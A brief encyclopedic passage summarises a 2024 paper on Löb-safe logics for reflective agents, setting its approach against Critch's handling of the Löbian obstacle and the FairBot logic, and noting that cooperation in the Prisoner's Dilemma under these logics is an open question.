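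*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) takes the opposite approach from Critch by developing logics for an agent's beliefs that are meant to avoid the Löbian obstacle. In the logic behind FairBot, Löb's theorem holds but the general principle "if A is provable, then A" does not. Whether agents that reason with the paper's logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is still an open question.
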